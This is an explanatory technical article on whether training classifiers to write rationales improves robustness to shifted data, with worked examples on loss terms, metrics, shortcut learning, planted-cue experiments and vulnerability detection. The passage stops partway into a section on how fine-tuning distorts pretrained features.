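# Fine-tuning classifiers with and without rationales: performance on shifted data

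## Two ways to fine-tune a classifier and how to test it on shifted data

A text classifier sorts text into a fixed set of categories, such as spam and not spam. A common way to build one is to train a language model further on examples labeled with the correct category. Usually each example contains only the text and its label, but some developers add a rationale, a statement of why the label fits the text, and train the classifier to produce that too. A person or another model writes the rationales. Developers hope that the classifier will then learn the rule people had in mind rather than a pattern that happens to predict the labels in the training examples. If it does, the benefit should appear mainly on shifted data, which is test data from a different distribution than the training data (often called "out-of-distribution data"). On in-distribution data, which comes from the same distribution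 but isn't used in training, such a pattern usually works about as well as the real rule.

### Reading a label off a language model

*Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (Ludan, Meng and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a social media post: "@AnonymousCookie I can't wait to see the new planet of the apes." The post is plainly not offensive, but a classifier can label it offensive. It will serve as a running example.

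A language model that generates text assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, a training program runs the model over an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model's internal weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. A pretrained model therefore contains a lot of information about films, usernames and insults, but given the post above, it would most likely write more posts instead of labeling the post. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one task, here posts paired with "Offensive" or "Not offensive". The training set can be much smaller than the one used in pretraining. Ludan and colleagues used 1,000 examples per run, and Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained classifiers of unsafe prompts on 29,095.

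There are two usual ways to fine-tune a pretrained model to output a label. The first is to add a classification head, a small new network on top of the pretrained one. In the text-generating model that Alderete and colleagues used, the head takes the 1,024 numbers that the model computes at the last token of the input and turns them into two scores, one per label. The label with the higher score is the prediction. The second is to have the model generate the label as a word through its existing output layer, which spreads probability over roughly 50,000 tokens, so fine-tuning has to move that probability onto the label words. In Alderete and colleagues' experiment, switching from a head to a generated word changed accuracy by less than a percentage point, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

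A classification head cannot write a sentence, so training on written rationales normally means generating the label as text too. The model may then produce something that is not a valid label. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) fine-tuned models of several sizes on hate-speech tasks. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 29.4 points, compared with 70.3 for the 4-billion version. They attributed its particularly poor results to its frequent failure to answer "yes" or "no" when the task required it. A very low score for a small generative model may therefore reflect invalid answers more than poor classification. Researchers need a rule for handling such answers. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) took the first generated token as the label for one of their two models. Alderete and colleagues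 counted an unrecognisable answer as wrong, which happened less than once in a thousand times in their trained models.

### The two losses

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. Write x for the post, y for the correct label and r for the rationale. In label-only fine-tuning, the loss on one example is

−log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the correct label after reading the post. If the model gives "Not offensive" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At 0.1 it is about 2.3. Nothing else enters. Any feature of the post that helps to predict the label will bring the loss down, whether or not it has anything to do with offence. Suppose every offensive post in the training set mentions a username and no other post does. Then "a username means offensive" fits the training data perfectly, and the post about the apes comes out as offensive.

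In rationale-first training, the model writes the rationale and then the label. One of the training examples in Ludan and colleagues' paper is a post claiming that women shouldn't be sports announcers. The target text is "This post implies that women are not competent", followed by "Offensive". The probability of that whole target is p(r | x) times p(y | x, r), and taking the negative logarithm gives a sum:

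−log p(r | x) − log p(y | x, r)

*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same objective and compares it with label-only training at the same settings.

The label term has changed, and not only by gaining company. It now conditions on the rationale as well as the post, and a good rationale nearly gives the label away. Once the text reads "implies that women are not competent", very little is left to decide, so the label term can fall close to zero while the model still has plenty to learn about getting from the post to the rationale. During training the model sees the correct rationale before it predicts the label. At test time it has to write its own, and a bad one can take the label down with it. In principle the model's overall probability for a label is a sum over every rationale it might write, each weighted by how likely the model is to write it:

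p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

A system usually generates one rationale and uses the label that follows, without computing that sum. Zhu and colleagues had the model generate ten rationales and took the most frequent answer.

The rationale's length also matters, because −log p(r | x) is a sum with one term per token. In the version Alderete and colleagues trained, a label with a one-sentence reason had an average of 37 tokens that counted toward the loss, compared with two for the label alone. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* that training programs commonly average the loss over all tokens in a batch, which lets long rationales outweigh the labels. With a 37-token target, the one word that decides the classification would carry less than 3% of the weight.

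### Variants of rationale training

Label-first training reverses the order, with the loss −log p(y | x) − log p(r | x, y). The label is out before the first word of the rationale, so the rationale can influence the label only through what it did to the weights during training. Yang and colleagues train on targets of this form: the label, the word "explanation", then the text. (The order affects accuracy, and not always in the direction one would guess.)

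Mixed training combines examples with and without rationales. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) included every training example twice, once with the label alone and once with the label and a rationale, after early trials in which this worked better than using only the versions with rationales. Shi and colleagues separated the two tasks, so the model learns to produce the label from a post in one example and the rationale from the same post in another. They also tried averaging the loss separately over label tokens and rationale tokens and adding the two averages, which keeps a long rationale from reducing the label's weight in the loss.

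In a pipeline with a separate rationale writer, one model writes a rationale from the post and another predicts the label from that rationale.

In another kind of rationale, an annotator highlights the parts of the input that justify the label. Training can then, for instance, steer the model's attention toward them. Yang and colleagues note that free-text rationales can also state background knowledge that the input leaves out. In the post about sports announcers, an annotator could highlight "women just shouldn't be" but not the claim about competence, because the post doesn't state it.

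### How test data can shift

Data can shift in several quite different ways, and there is no reason to expect rationales to help equally with all of them. The joint distribution of posts and labels, p(x, y), factors into either p(x) · p(y | x) or p(y) · p(x | y), and *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies shifts by which factor changes.

One kind of shift happens when a cue stops predicting the label. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) defines this narrowly as a change in how the label and the cue occur together, while the proportions of the labels and the kind of input that goes with each combination of label and cue stay the same. In its example, most men in the training photographs have dark hair, but a test photograph shows a blond man. In the running example, usernames go with offensive posts in training and with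 all sorts of posts in the test. Ludan and colleagues deliberately built training sets in which the cue predicted the label, with 500 posts that had both the positive label and the cue and 500 that had neither.

When text comes from a new source, p(x) changes but the correct label for any given text stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs and then used on cartoons. For offensive posts, it might mean training on Twitter and testing on comments under news articles. Edman and colleagues measured something close to this by merging 36 English hate-speech datasets. The model averaged 70.3 points over 17 tasks when its training data included the test dataset's own training portion, and 56.4 when they left that portion out. Real shifts tend to mix several changes, and not all of this drop of about 14 points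 comes from unfamiliar text. The datasets also follow different annotation guidelines and have different label proportions. In one, 51% of the hateful posts aim at a specific target, while in two others the figure is 85% or more.

Changed class proportions are easy to overlook because the posts themselves can look familiar. According to *NaijaHate* (2024), 31% of the posts in English hate-speech datasets are hateful, against 0.16% on Nigerian Twitter. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) annotated random samples of tweets from a single day and found that an average of 0.7% were hateful. They then tested publicly available detectors of the time on those samples. Average precision, which summarises how many of the flagged posts are truly hateful across all possible thresholds, was 9.4%, against 40% on academic datasets. Some of that gap arises because average precision falls when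 hate is rare, even if the detector is no worse at telling posts apart. A detector that scored posts at random would get an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful posts. But the detectors also ranked many merely offensive tweets near the top, which rarity doesn't explain.

Last, the labelling rule can change, so that the same post needs a different label. This is routine in content moderation. Meta lists 25 dated versions of its hate speech policy between May 2018 and February 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 the company began to allow claims that gay people are mentally ill, which it had previously banned. A classifier that had learned the old rule perfectly would now mislabel every such post. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest kind of shift for any learning method, since none can be robust to arbitrary changes in how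 labels depend on inputs. That seems right for a classifier that sees only the post, but one that also reads the current policy might still label posts correctly.

### Measuring performance

Suppose a classifier gives each post a score and flags it as offensive if the score passes a threshold. Each test set below has 100 offensive and 100 inoffensive posts, and the numbers are invented.

| Test set and threshold | Offensive, flagged | Offensive, missed | Inoffensive, flagged | Inoffensive, passed |
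|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, usual threshold | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Shifted, usual threshold | 80 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Shifted, stricter threshold | 35 | 65 | 5 | 95 |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, 180 of 200 (90%) in the top row and 140 of 200 (70%) in the middle one. The accuracy drop is the difference, 20 points. Ludan and colleagues instead use the term for the difference between two models on the same test set, one fine-tuned on data with a planted cue and the other on data without it. Their version isolates the harm from the training data, whereas comparing one model on two test sets also picks up any difference in how hard the tests are. A small drop can mislead under either definition. A model that goes from 75% to 68% drops only 7 points but is still less accurate on the shifted posts than the one in the table.

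F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that are offensive, with recall, the share of offensive posts that the classifier flags. In the middle row precision is 80/120, or 66.7%, and recall is 80%. F1 is their harmonic mean:

2 × 66.7 × 80 / (66.7 + 80) ≈ 72.7%

The same calculation with "inoffensive" as the target label gives 66.7%. The average of the two scores, about 69.7%, is macro-F1, the main score in the studies by Edman and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues. The overall accuracy of 70% doesn't show that accuracy is 20 points higher on offensive posts (80%) than on inoffensive ones (60%).

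F1 depends heavily on class proportions. If the middle row's classifier were run unchanged on 10,000 posts of which 0.7% were offensive, it would catch 56 of the 70 offensive posts and wrongly flag 3,972 others. Its precision would drop to 1.4% and its F1 to under 3%. Plain accuracy, by contrast, can be misleadingly high when one class dominates. Alderete and colleagues note that a classifier that always answers "safe" is right 92.7% of the time on one collection of chat prompts. They rely instead on balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, which would be 50% for that classifier.

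In the middle row, the classifier flags 40 of 100 inoffensive posts, a false-positive rate few moderation teams would accept. Measuring recall at a fixed false-positive rate means first choosing a limit they would accept, such as 5%. Raising the threshold until only 5 inoffensive posts are flagged gives the bottom row, where the classifier still catches 35 of the 100 offensive posts, so its recall at a 5% false-positive rate is 35%.

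ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen offensive post has a higher score than a randomly chosen inoffensive one. It needs no threshold. Random scoring gets 0.5 and a perfect ordering gets 1. The middle and bottom rows come from the same scores, so they have the same ROC-AUC. The measure therefore helps distinguish a badly placed threshold, which is easy to fix, from a bad ordering, which isn't. ROC-AUC needs a score for each post, and a model that only generates a label word gives none unless someone reads off the probabilities of the label words. This is awkward for rationale-first models because those probabilities depend on which rationale the model happened to write. Zhu and colleagues used the share of the ten votes as a confidence, which can take only eleven values for a two-way label.

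### What a fair comparison holds fixed

An experiment that tests the effect of rationales has to change only the rationales. The models being compared need the same base model, with the same earlier training. Ross and colleagues avoided the standard version of the T5 language model because it had already been trained on the full dataset whose size they wanted to vary. The models also need the same fine-tuning examples. Zhu and colleagues kept only model-written rationales that led to the correct answer. Such a filter may discard the hardest examples, so the label-only model needs the same filtered set. Truncation can also give the models different amounts of the input. Alderete and colleagues cut prompts to 128 tokens for models that generate their answers and 256 for models with a classification head, and 81.3% of the adversarial harmful prompts in one of their test sets were longer than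 128 tokens.

The training schedule causes the most problems when comparing methods. Alderete and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them. At conventional learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each update), full fine-tuning led by 2.06 points on one model. When they ran the same search for the best rate under both methods, LoRA led by 0.37. A gain from rationales could shrink in the same way, because the same settings may suit one model better than the other. In Alderete and colleagues' LoRA runs, adding a reason after the label gained 4.00 points. But halving the label-only model's learning rate improved it by 1.67 points, and they did not retrain the model with reasons at the lower rate, so it is unclear how much of the 4 points came from the reasons. Zhu and colleagues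 checked for this problem on three datasets, trying learning rates across a thousandfold range and two to six passes through the data. The search did not change whether rationales helped, hurt or made no difference on any of the three.

Accuracy also varies with the random seed. Over 15 runs that differed only in seed, the accuracy of Alderete and colleagues' label-only LoRA model had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. If accuracy is roughly normally distributed across runs, two runs with the same setup but different seeds will differ by at least 2 points about half the time.

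## Shortcut learning and whether rationales reduce it

A false cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no causal link to it, like the usernames in the running example. A shortcut is a rule that relies on such a cue. Label-only fine-tuning is prone to shortcuts because many rules usually fit the same set of labels.

### Why labels leave the rule open

The skewed training set that Ludan and colleagues built for the username cue contains only offensive posts that mention a username and inoffensive posts that don't. "Flag every post with a username" and "flag every offensive post" therefore both get all 1,000 training labels right, and a model that follows either rule can bring −log p(y | x) close to zero on every example. The two rules give different answers only on offensive posts without a username and inoffensive posts with one, and the training set has neither.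 If usernames are equally common in the two classes of a balanced test set, the offensiveness rule still labels every post correctly, while the username rule labels half of them correctly.

Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights step by step to lower the loss, tends to find the easier of two such rules. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this shortcut bias or simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme case, in which networks could use one simple feature or any of 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling all 249 complex features at test time did no harm, but scrambling the simple one reduced accuracy to chance. In experiments in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), the real feature predicted the label 90% of the time, and networks could still rely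 more on a less predictive cue if it was easy enough to extract, for instance because it took up more pixels. These experiments mostly used small networks and image models. A pretrained language model already has some representation of insults, which should make the real rule easier to learn, but the presence of an "@" seems about as simple as a text feature can be.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put a price on simplicity. They model a learner as something that looks for the shortest total description of its training labels. The cost of a rule is

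L(rule) + N · D(rule)

where L is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct the rule's imperfect predictions. Suppose the real rule predicts every label but takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the username rule (an invented figure). If 5% of the posts break the username pattern, the username rule costs about 0.29 extra bits per post, and the real rule becomes cheaper after roughly 3,500 posts. If only 1% break the pattern, that takes about 12,400 posts. If none do, the username rule costs nothing extra and no number of posts is enough. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits with colour as the false cue, and the networks switched from one feature to another much as the theory predicted.

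So a perfect cue creates a tie that the simpler rule wins. An imperfect cue causes trouble for another reason, which has nothing to do with simplicity: on the training distribution, it is real evidence. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, work out how much an ideal learner would use it. They assume that the model reproduces the training probabilities exactly, and that the cue and the relevant content of the post are independent once the label is known. Then

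log-odds(offensive | post) = log-odds(offensive | content) + log [ P(cue | offensive) / P(cue | inoffensive) ]

Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If usernames appear in 90% of offensive training posts and 10% of inoffensive ones, a username adds log 9, or about 2.2, to the log-odds that a post is offensive. This raises a post that is 20% likely to be offensive from its content alone to 69%, so the classifier flags it. That is correct on the training distribution, but it is a false alarm on shifted data where usernames don't predict offensiveness. As the cue gets closer to perfect, the added term grows without limit and eventually outweighs even the most harmless content.

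### How a rationale could break the tie, and why it might not

Rationale-first training adds the term −log p(r | x) to the loss. For the post about sports announcers, the model has to predict the words "women are not competent", and the username in the post doesn't help it do so. A model that relied only on usernames would continue to have a high loss on those words. To reduce the loss, it has to identify whom the post insults and how, and then it needs to learn almost nothing more to predict the label. Since the model now has to encode most of the real rule anyway, the username rule no longer saves much description length.

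*CoT Information* (2025) formalizes this idea. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, reasoning that a model writes out before its answer.) With labels alone, the number of examples a learner needs to get its error below ε grows roughly as d/ε, where d measures the size of the class of candidate rules. When the learner also sees the reasoning, the number grows as d/I(ε), where I(ε) measures how reliably the reasoning and labels together expose a rule whose error is above ε. If the reasoning is informative, I(ε) is much larger than ε and the learner needs far fewer examples. However, ε is the error on the training distribution, where the username rule makes no errors. The theorem supports the general idea that reasoning helps distinguish between rules, but it doesn't guarantee that a rationale will eliminate the username rule.

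The wording of the rationales shows how training on them might fail to reduce shortcut learning. For offensive posts, a typical rationale in Ludan and colleagues' data starts "This post implies that". For the post about the apes, the rationale is "this post does not imply anything offensive." The words "does not" give away the label before the rationale has mentioned anything in the post, and in the skewed data a username predicts those words as well as it predicts the label. A model could use the username to choose between "implies" and "does not imply", use the post only to fill in the rest of the sentence, and then write the matching label. It would then have learned a lot about insults from the extra loss but would still choose the label from the username.

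Models can also learn shortcuts in the reasoning itself. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, studied models that write out every step of a computation, such as evaluating add(square(double(2)), 1). If an intermediate value always equals the final answer in the training data, a model can learn to copy that value instead of computing the answer. The models did well on new examples from the training distribution but collapsed on reasoning only modestly longer than they had trained on. Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, argue that when rationales don't support their answers, small models learn false correlations between questions and answers instead. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) argues more generally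 that shortcuts still drive most of the weight updates when reasoning is added to the training data, so a model can write plausible steps and still rely on a shortcut.

### Planted cues in GPT-3 and smaller models

Whether rationales reduce shortcut learning is thus an empirical question, and Ludan and colleagues ran the most direct test of it. Their results cover seven older models, all from 2022 or earlier: four sizes of GPT-3 (2.7 to 175 billion parameters), OPT with 1.3 billion, and the much smaller T5-base and BART-base. Every model trained on rationales written by people and wrote its own rationale before the label.

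The four tasks each had two labels. In ComVE, the model picks the more sensible of two sentences. In CREAK, it classifies a claim as true or false. In e-SNLI, it determines whether one sentence follows from another. SBIC is the set of social media posts used in the running example. For each task, the researchers planted one cue at a time by selecting training examples in which the cue matched the label perfectly. The four main cues were an input longer than the median, a first verb in the present tense, a plural first noun, and membership in one of two clusters that an algorithm had formed by grouping inputs with similar meanings. They tested on 500 examples without this skew and, for comparison, also trained on 1,000 examples without it.

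They measured accuracy and also the prediction-cue correlation, which is the correlation between a model's predicted labels and the presence of the cue. A value of 1 means that the predictions follow the cue exactly, and 0 means that they are uncorrelated with it. The table below shows the results for the largest GPT-3 model, averaged over the four cues. Each cell gives the label-only result first and the result with rationales second.

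| Task | Accuracy without a cue | Accuracy with a planted cue | Prediction-cue correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 97.0 → 95.6 | 91.9 → 91.7 | 0.140 → 0.095 |
| CREAK | 84.2 → 85.0 | 69.1 → 79.1 | 0.540 → 0.232 |
| e-SNLI | 91.6 → 89.2 | 71.4 → 84.4 | 0.494 → 0.179 |
| SBIC | 79.0 → 75.0 | 67.9 → 70.4 | 0.363 → 0.161 |

Averaged over the tasks, the correlation fell from 0.384 to 0.167. Accuracy rose by 13 points on e-SNLI and 10 on CREAK, but hardly changed on ComVE, where the label-only model had mostly ignored the cues. The same pattern holds for individual cues. The label-only model's correlation with the cue averaged 0.470 where rationales raised accuracy and 0.128 where they lowered it. Rationales seem to help mainly when a model relies on such cues, rather than improving accuracy in general. Their content can't explain the whole gain, though, because some of it remained when the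 researchers shuffled the rationales among examples with the same label.

Without a planted cue, rationales lowered the largest model's accuracy by 1 to 4 points on three tasks and raised it by 0.8 points on CREAK. With 500 test examples, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1 to 2 points, so any one of these drops could be noise. The effect is much clearer in the smaller GPT-3 models. The averages below are calculated from the per-task accuracies on all four tasks.

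| GPT-3 model | Parameters | Points lost without a cue | Points gained with a planted cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2.7 billion | 13.2 | 1.8 |
| Babbage | 6.7 billion | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Curie | 13 billion | 5.1 | 8.4 |
| Davinci | 175 billion | 1.8 | 6.3 |

The accuracy lost by training with rationales shrinks steadily as models get larger. Ludan and colleagues suggest this is because larger models write better rationales, which seems plausible. They also describe Davinci as the model that gains most, but Curie gains more according to the accuracies they list for each task, so the benefit doesn't clearly keep growing beyond 13 billion parameters. Rationales look like a poor choice for a model of Ada's size, since they lower accuracy by 13 points when there is no strong cue and raise it by less than 2 when there is one.

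Rationales lowered the average accuracy of T5-base (220 million parameters) and BART-base (110 million) on every task, with or without a cue. BART's accuracy on e-SNLI without a cue fell from 85.6% to 46.2%, which is worse than guessing on a balanced two-way test, so many of its outputs probably weren't valid labels. The drop in accuracy when a cue is planted can also be a misleading measure of robustness. On e-SNLI, planting a cue lowered BART's accuracy by only 2.1 points with rationales, compared with 30.6 points with labels only, but the version with rationales was still less accurate on that test (44.1% versus 55.0%).

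To test weaker cues than the perfect ones above, the researchers added exceptions to the cluster cue on e-SNLI and retrained the largest model. At a correlation of 0.2 between cue and label, label-only training was ahead, 91.4% to 86.8%, and at 0.6 it still led by 3 points. Training with rationales was ahead at 0.8 (87.0% to 84.2%) and led by more than 18 points at 1.0 (79.8% to 61.4%). Rationales therefore helped only once the correlation reached about 0.8, where roughly nine in ten training examples fit the cue. The exact crossing point is uncertain. In the main experiment, the same perfect-cue condition gave 89.2% with rationales and 70.6% without, each more than 9 points higher than here. The gap between the methods was almost the same, but when accuracies can vary this much, a 3-point lead in a single run is weak evidence.

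Training on 4,000 examples instead of 1,000 fits the argument about ties. With a perfect cue, label-only accuracy slipped from 61.4% to 58.8%, since the extra examples were all of the same two kinds and gave no reason to abandon the cue. With rationales it rose from 79.8% to 87.6%. (The comparison isn't clean, because the larger runs used one pass through the data instead of four and a higher learning rate.)

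The method failed on the cue that Ludan and colleagues use to introduce it. When they planted username mentions in the SBIC posts, the label-only model had a prediction-cue correlation of 0.991. With rationales, the correlation was still 0.915, and accuracy was lower, at 38.3% compared with 42.6%. Both accuracies are below 50%, presumably because usernames are slightly more common in inoffensive posts in unskewed data, so following the cue is worse than guessing. Rationale training therefore doesn't reliably correct the prediction for the post about the apes. According to the researchers, a single "@" is so easy to detect that the model learns it even with rationales. The stock openings of the SBIC rationales may also have contributed, since a username could predict those too. On e-SNLI, by contrast, rationales almost eliminated the effect of words such as "woman" and "girl". The correlation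 fell from 0.684 to 0.080, and accuracy rose from 55.8% to 86.6%.

### Natural cues are weaker and more numerous

A cue strength of 0.8 is unlikely in ordinary data. Before any filtering, Ludan and colleagues checked five cues on each of their four datasets. The correlation with the label was below 0.1 in 15 of the 20 cases, and the largest was 0.378. If natural data contained no stronger cues, and if cues acted one at a time, the study's results would imply that rationales usually reduce accuracy slightly and bring no improvement.

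But weak cues add up in SNLI, the dataset that e-SNLI extends with explanations. A model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), a small classifier that never sees the premise gets 61.6% right, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 89.4% when it sees the premise too. The people who wrote the hypotheses introduced these cues unintentionally, through writing habits that differ by label.

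A correlation in the data also doesn't mean that a model uses it. In MNLI, a similar dataset, the word "never" is correlated with the contradiction label (odds ratio 2.86). To test whether models depend on such patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava (*UNMASK*, 2026) had a language model edit each example to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, then checked whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. BERT, an older text classifier, depended on nine of the ten patterns tested, and RoBERTa, a closely related model fine-tuned on the same data, depended on six. In sentiment data, the researchers found patterns that correlated with the label, but none that the models relied on. A planted cue avoids this uncertainty because the experimenter can see directly how far predictions follow it.

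Natural cues can still greatly reduce accuracy for particular groups. In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) compared planted and natural cues using worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all combinations of label and cue. For the planted cue, they rewrote most positive film reviews in Gen Z slang and most negative ones in mock Shakespearean. When 90% of the training reviews matched this pattern, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and near zero for a GPT-2 model that scored the review under each possible label. For natural cues, they used online comments that mention identities such as "Muslim" or "gay", and the smallest GPT-2-style model again scored zero on its worst group. Versions that read the comment and then predicted the label did much better, at 53% and 54% for the medium and large sizes, so how a model computes its label can matter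 a great deal even when the data stay the same.

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) raised the share of training data affected by spurious correlations from 10% to 90% in several synthetic tasks. Models often got worse, but not always. The evidence on rationales is less encouraging for natural cues than for planted ones. Ross and colleagues found that training with rationales tended to increase reliance on natural cues when training data were plentiful.

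### Vulnerable code and its patches

In a more recent test from software security, *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters to decide whether a C or C++ function contains a security flaw. They suspected that models trained only on labels learn what flawed code tends to look like without learning what makes it flawed, a failure they call the Semantic Trap.

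To test for shortcut learning, they built two datasets around the same 24,747 vulnerable functions. The safe examples are unrelated functions in the first dataset and patched versions of the vulnerable functions in the second. A patched version may differ from the original by a single condition. A model can do well on the first dataset by learning general patterns, but on the second it has to notice the flaw. A strong language model wrote the rationales after seeing the correct label, the category of the flaw and the developer's note about the fix. The fine-tuned models learned to write a rationale and then a verdict from the code alone.

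The table gives recall and the false-positive rate (the share of safe functions that the models flagged), averaged over the five models.

| Safe code in training | Safe code in the test | Label-only: recall / false positives | With rationales: recall / false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 83.4% / 24.7% | 58.2% / 25.6% |
| Unrelated | Patched | 97.3% / 94.6% | 60.4% / 55.8% |
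| Patched | Patched | 70.5% / 61.0% | 52.4% / 46.9% |
| Patched | Unrelated | 76.2% / 75.7% | 53.2% / 51.1% |

The second row is the main evidence for the trap. Label-only models that had trained on unrelated safe code flagged nearly 95% of patched functions as vulnerable. Rationales cut that to 56%, which Huang and colleagues read as a significant mitigation. But recall fell almost as far. What shows whether a detector can tell the two kinds of code apart is the difference between recall and false positives, because a detector that flagged functions at random would have the same rate for both. That difference only rose from 2.7 points to 4.5. Most of the drop in false alarms happened because the models flagged less of everything. (F1 even favours the label-only models here, because it is forgiving of a model that calls nearly everything vulnerable.)

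In the first row the difference fell from 58.7 points to 32.6, so rationales removed almost half of the models' ability to separate the classes on the easier test. It also fell, from 9.5 points to 5.5, when the models were trained and tested on patched code. That result is the most discouraging for rationales, since the patched training set was supposed to make the models focus on the flaw itself. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model that can't construct a complete argument for a flaw defaults to calling the code safe. The way they produced the rationales may also have contributed to the drop, since a developer's note about a fix can refer to facts that aren't visible in the function.

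The 94.6% may overstate the role of shortcuts, because part of the failure may come from memorising individual examples rather than relying on a general false cue. The models generated their answers deterministically, so a model's recall would be identical on the two test sets if they contained the same vulnerable functions. Label-only recall was 83.4% on one and 97.3% on the other, so the vulnerable functions must differ. Since both datasets draw on the same pool, many of the vulnerable functions in the patched test set were probably in the other dataset's training portion. A model that has memorised a vulnerable function is likely to flag a patched version that differs by one line.

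The strongest evidence for rationales comes from edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged. The researchers renamed parameters and functions, inserted comments, blank lines and code that can never run, and made a few similar changes. F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for label-only models. For models trained with rationales, it mostly fell by no more than 1.1 points, and in one case it rose slightly. Some of that stability arises because F1 can't fall much when a model is already close to guessing. But on the dataset with unrelated safe code, the models with rationales were well above guessing, so their stability there suggests that they relied less on names and layout.

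The researchers also checked whether accuracy depended on how much of the function a patch had changed. For label-only models, it did so only weakly. One of them, Qwen3-8B, had an F1 of 50.4% on the pairs that differed least and 63.1% on those that differed most, but the correlation between similarity and performance was below 0.1 in absolute value for all five models. With rationales, the researchers found no reliable correlation, but they caution that this doesn't prove the models avoided shortcut learning. Models with low recall score poorly on all pairs, which can hide a trend, and small changes are harder for anyone to judge, including a human expert.

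### Remedies that need to know the cue

Other methods target the cue directly, and most require someone to identify it first. One method sorts the training examples into groups by label and cue, then gives each group equal weight. Offensive posts without a username would together count as much as offensive posts with one, however rare they are, and the username would no longer help predict the label. This works only if the rare groups contain examples, which they don't when the training set is perfectly skewed.

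Editing the data can fill those gaps. For example, adding a username to an inoffensive post and keeping its label gives the training set a counterexample to the username rule. Matton and colleagues instead make the edits at test time, so the classifier needs no retraining. They use another model to rewrite the post with and without a username, then take a weighted average of the classifier's predictions for the versions. On two text classification benchmarks, this often came close to the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on balanced data. The method still requires a list of the cue's possible values and an editor that can change the cue without altering the rest of the post.

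Ravuru and Srivastava automate the search for cues. A language model generates patterns as short programs that return true or false for any text. The patterns that pass the statistical checks and the editing test described above define the groups. Retraining on balanced groups raised accuracy by up to 12.6 points on HANS, a test set designed to expose shortcuts based on overlapping words. For online comments, it matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy that an earlier method reached with hand-labelled identities.

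Rationale training needs no description of the cue, which is the main reason Ludan and colleagues proposed it. A person would struggle to spot the cluster cue in their experiments by reading the examples, let alone write it down as a rule. On e-SNLI with that cue planted, rationales raised the largest model's accuracy from 70.6% to 89.2%, the same as it scored with rationales and no cue.

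## Overfitting and the size of the training set

A classifier can also fail on new data even when no single false cue runs through the training set. It overfits when it learns details of its training examples that don't carry over to others. For instance, a model could learn a training post's label by memorizing the post's exact wording, which doesn't help it classify any other post. The usual symptom is a loss that keeps falling on the training examples while it rises on held-out ones. Rationales could reduce or worsen overfitting, depending largely on the size of the training set.

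### What 1,000 labels can settle

A binary label carries at most one bit of information, so 1,000 labelled posts contain at most 1,000 bits about which posts count as offensive. Labels carry less information when one class is rare. If 0.7% of posts are offensive, a label carries about 0.06 bits on average, and 1,000 labels carry about 60 bits. By comparison, a model with a billion 16-bit weights has 16 billion bits to set.

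A standard result in learning theory shows how little this guarantees. Suppose a learner picks any rule from a finite class H that gets every training label right, and suppose one rule in H is always correct. To have an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner needs no more than

m = (log |H| + log(1/δ)) / ε

training examples, where |H| is the number of rules and the logarithms are natural. For 5% error and 95% confidence, 1,000 examples are enough for a class of about 2⁶⁸ rules. That sounds like a lot, but 68 bits are barely enough to write down four 16-bit weights.

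Fine-tuning works even though many rules fit the training set, because gradient descent starts from the pretrained weights and usually ends up near them. Most of what a classifier does with an unfamiliar post therefore comes from pretraining, and its performance on shifted data depends partly on how much of the pretrained model's knowledge remains after fine-tuning.

### How fine-tuning can distort good features

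*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning of image classifiers with training only the classification head while the pretrained network stayed frozen. Averaged over ten datasets, full fine-tuning was more accurate on in-distribution data (85% versus 83%) but less accurate on shifted data (59% versus 66%).

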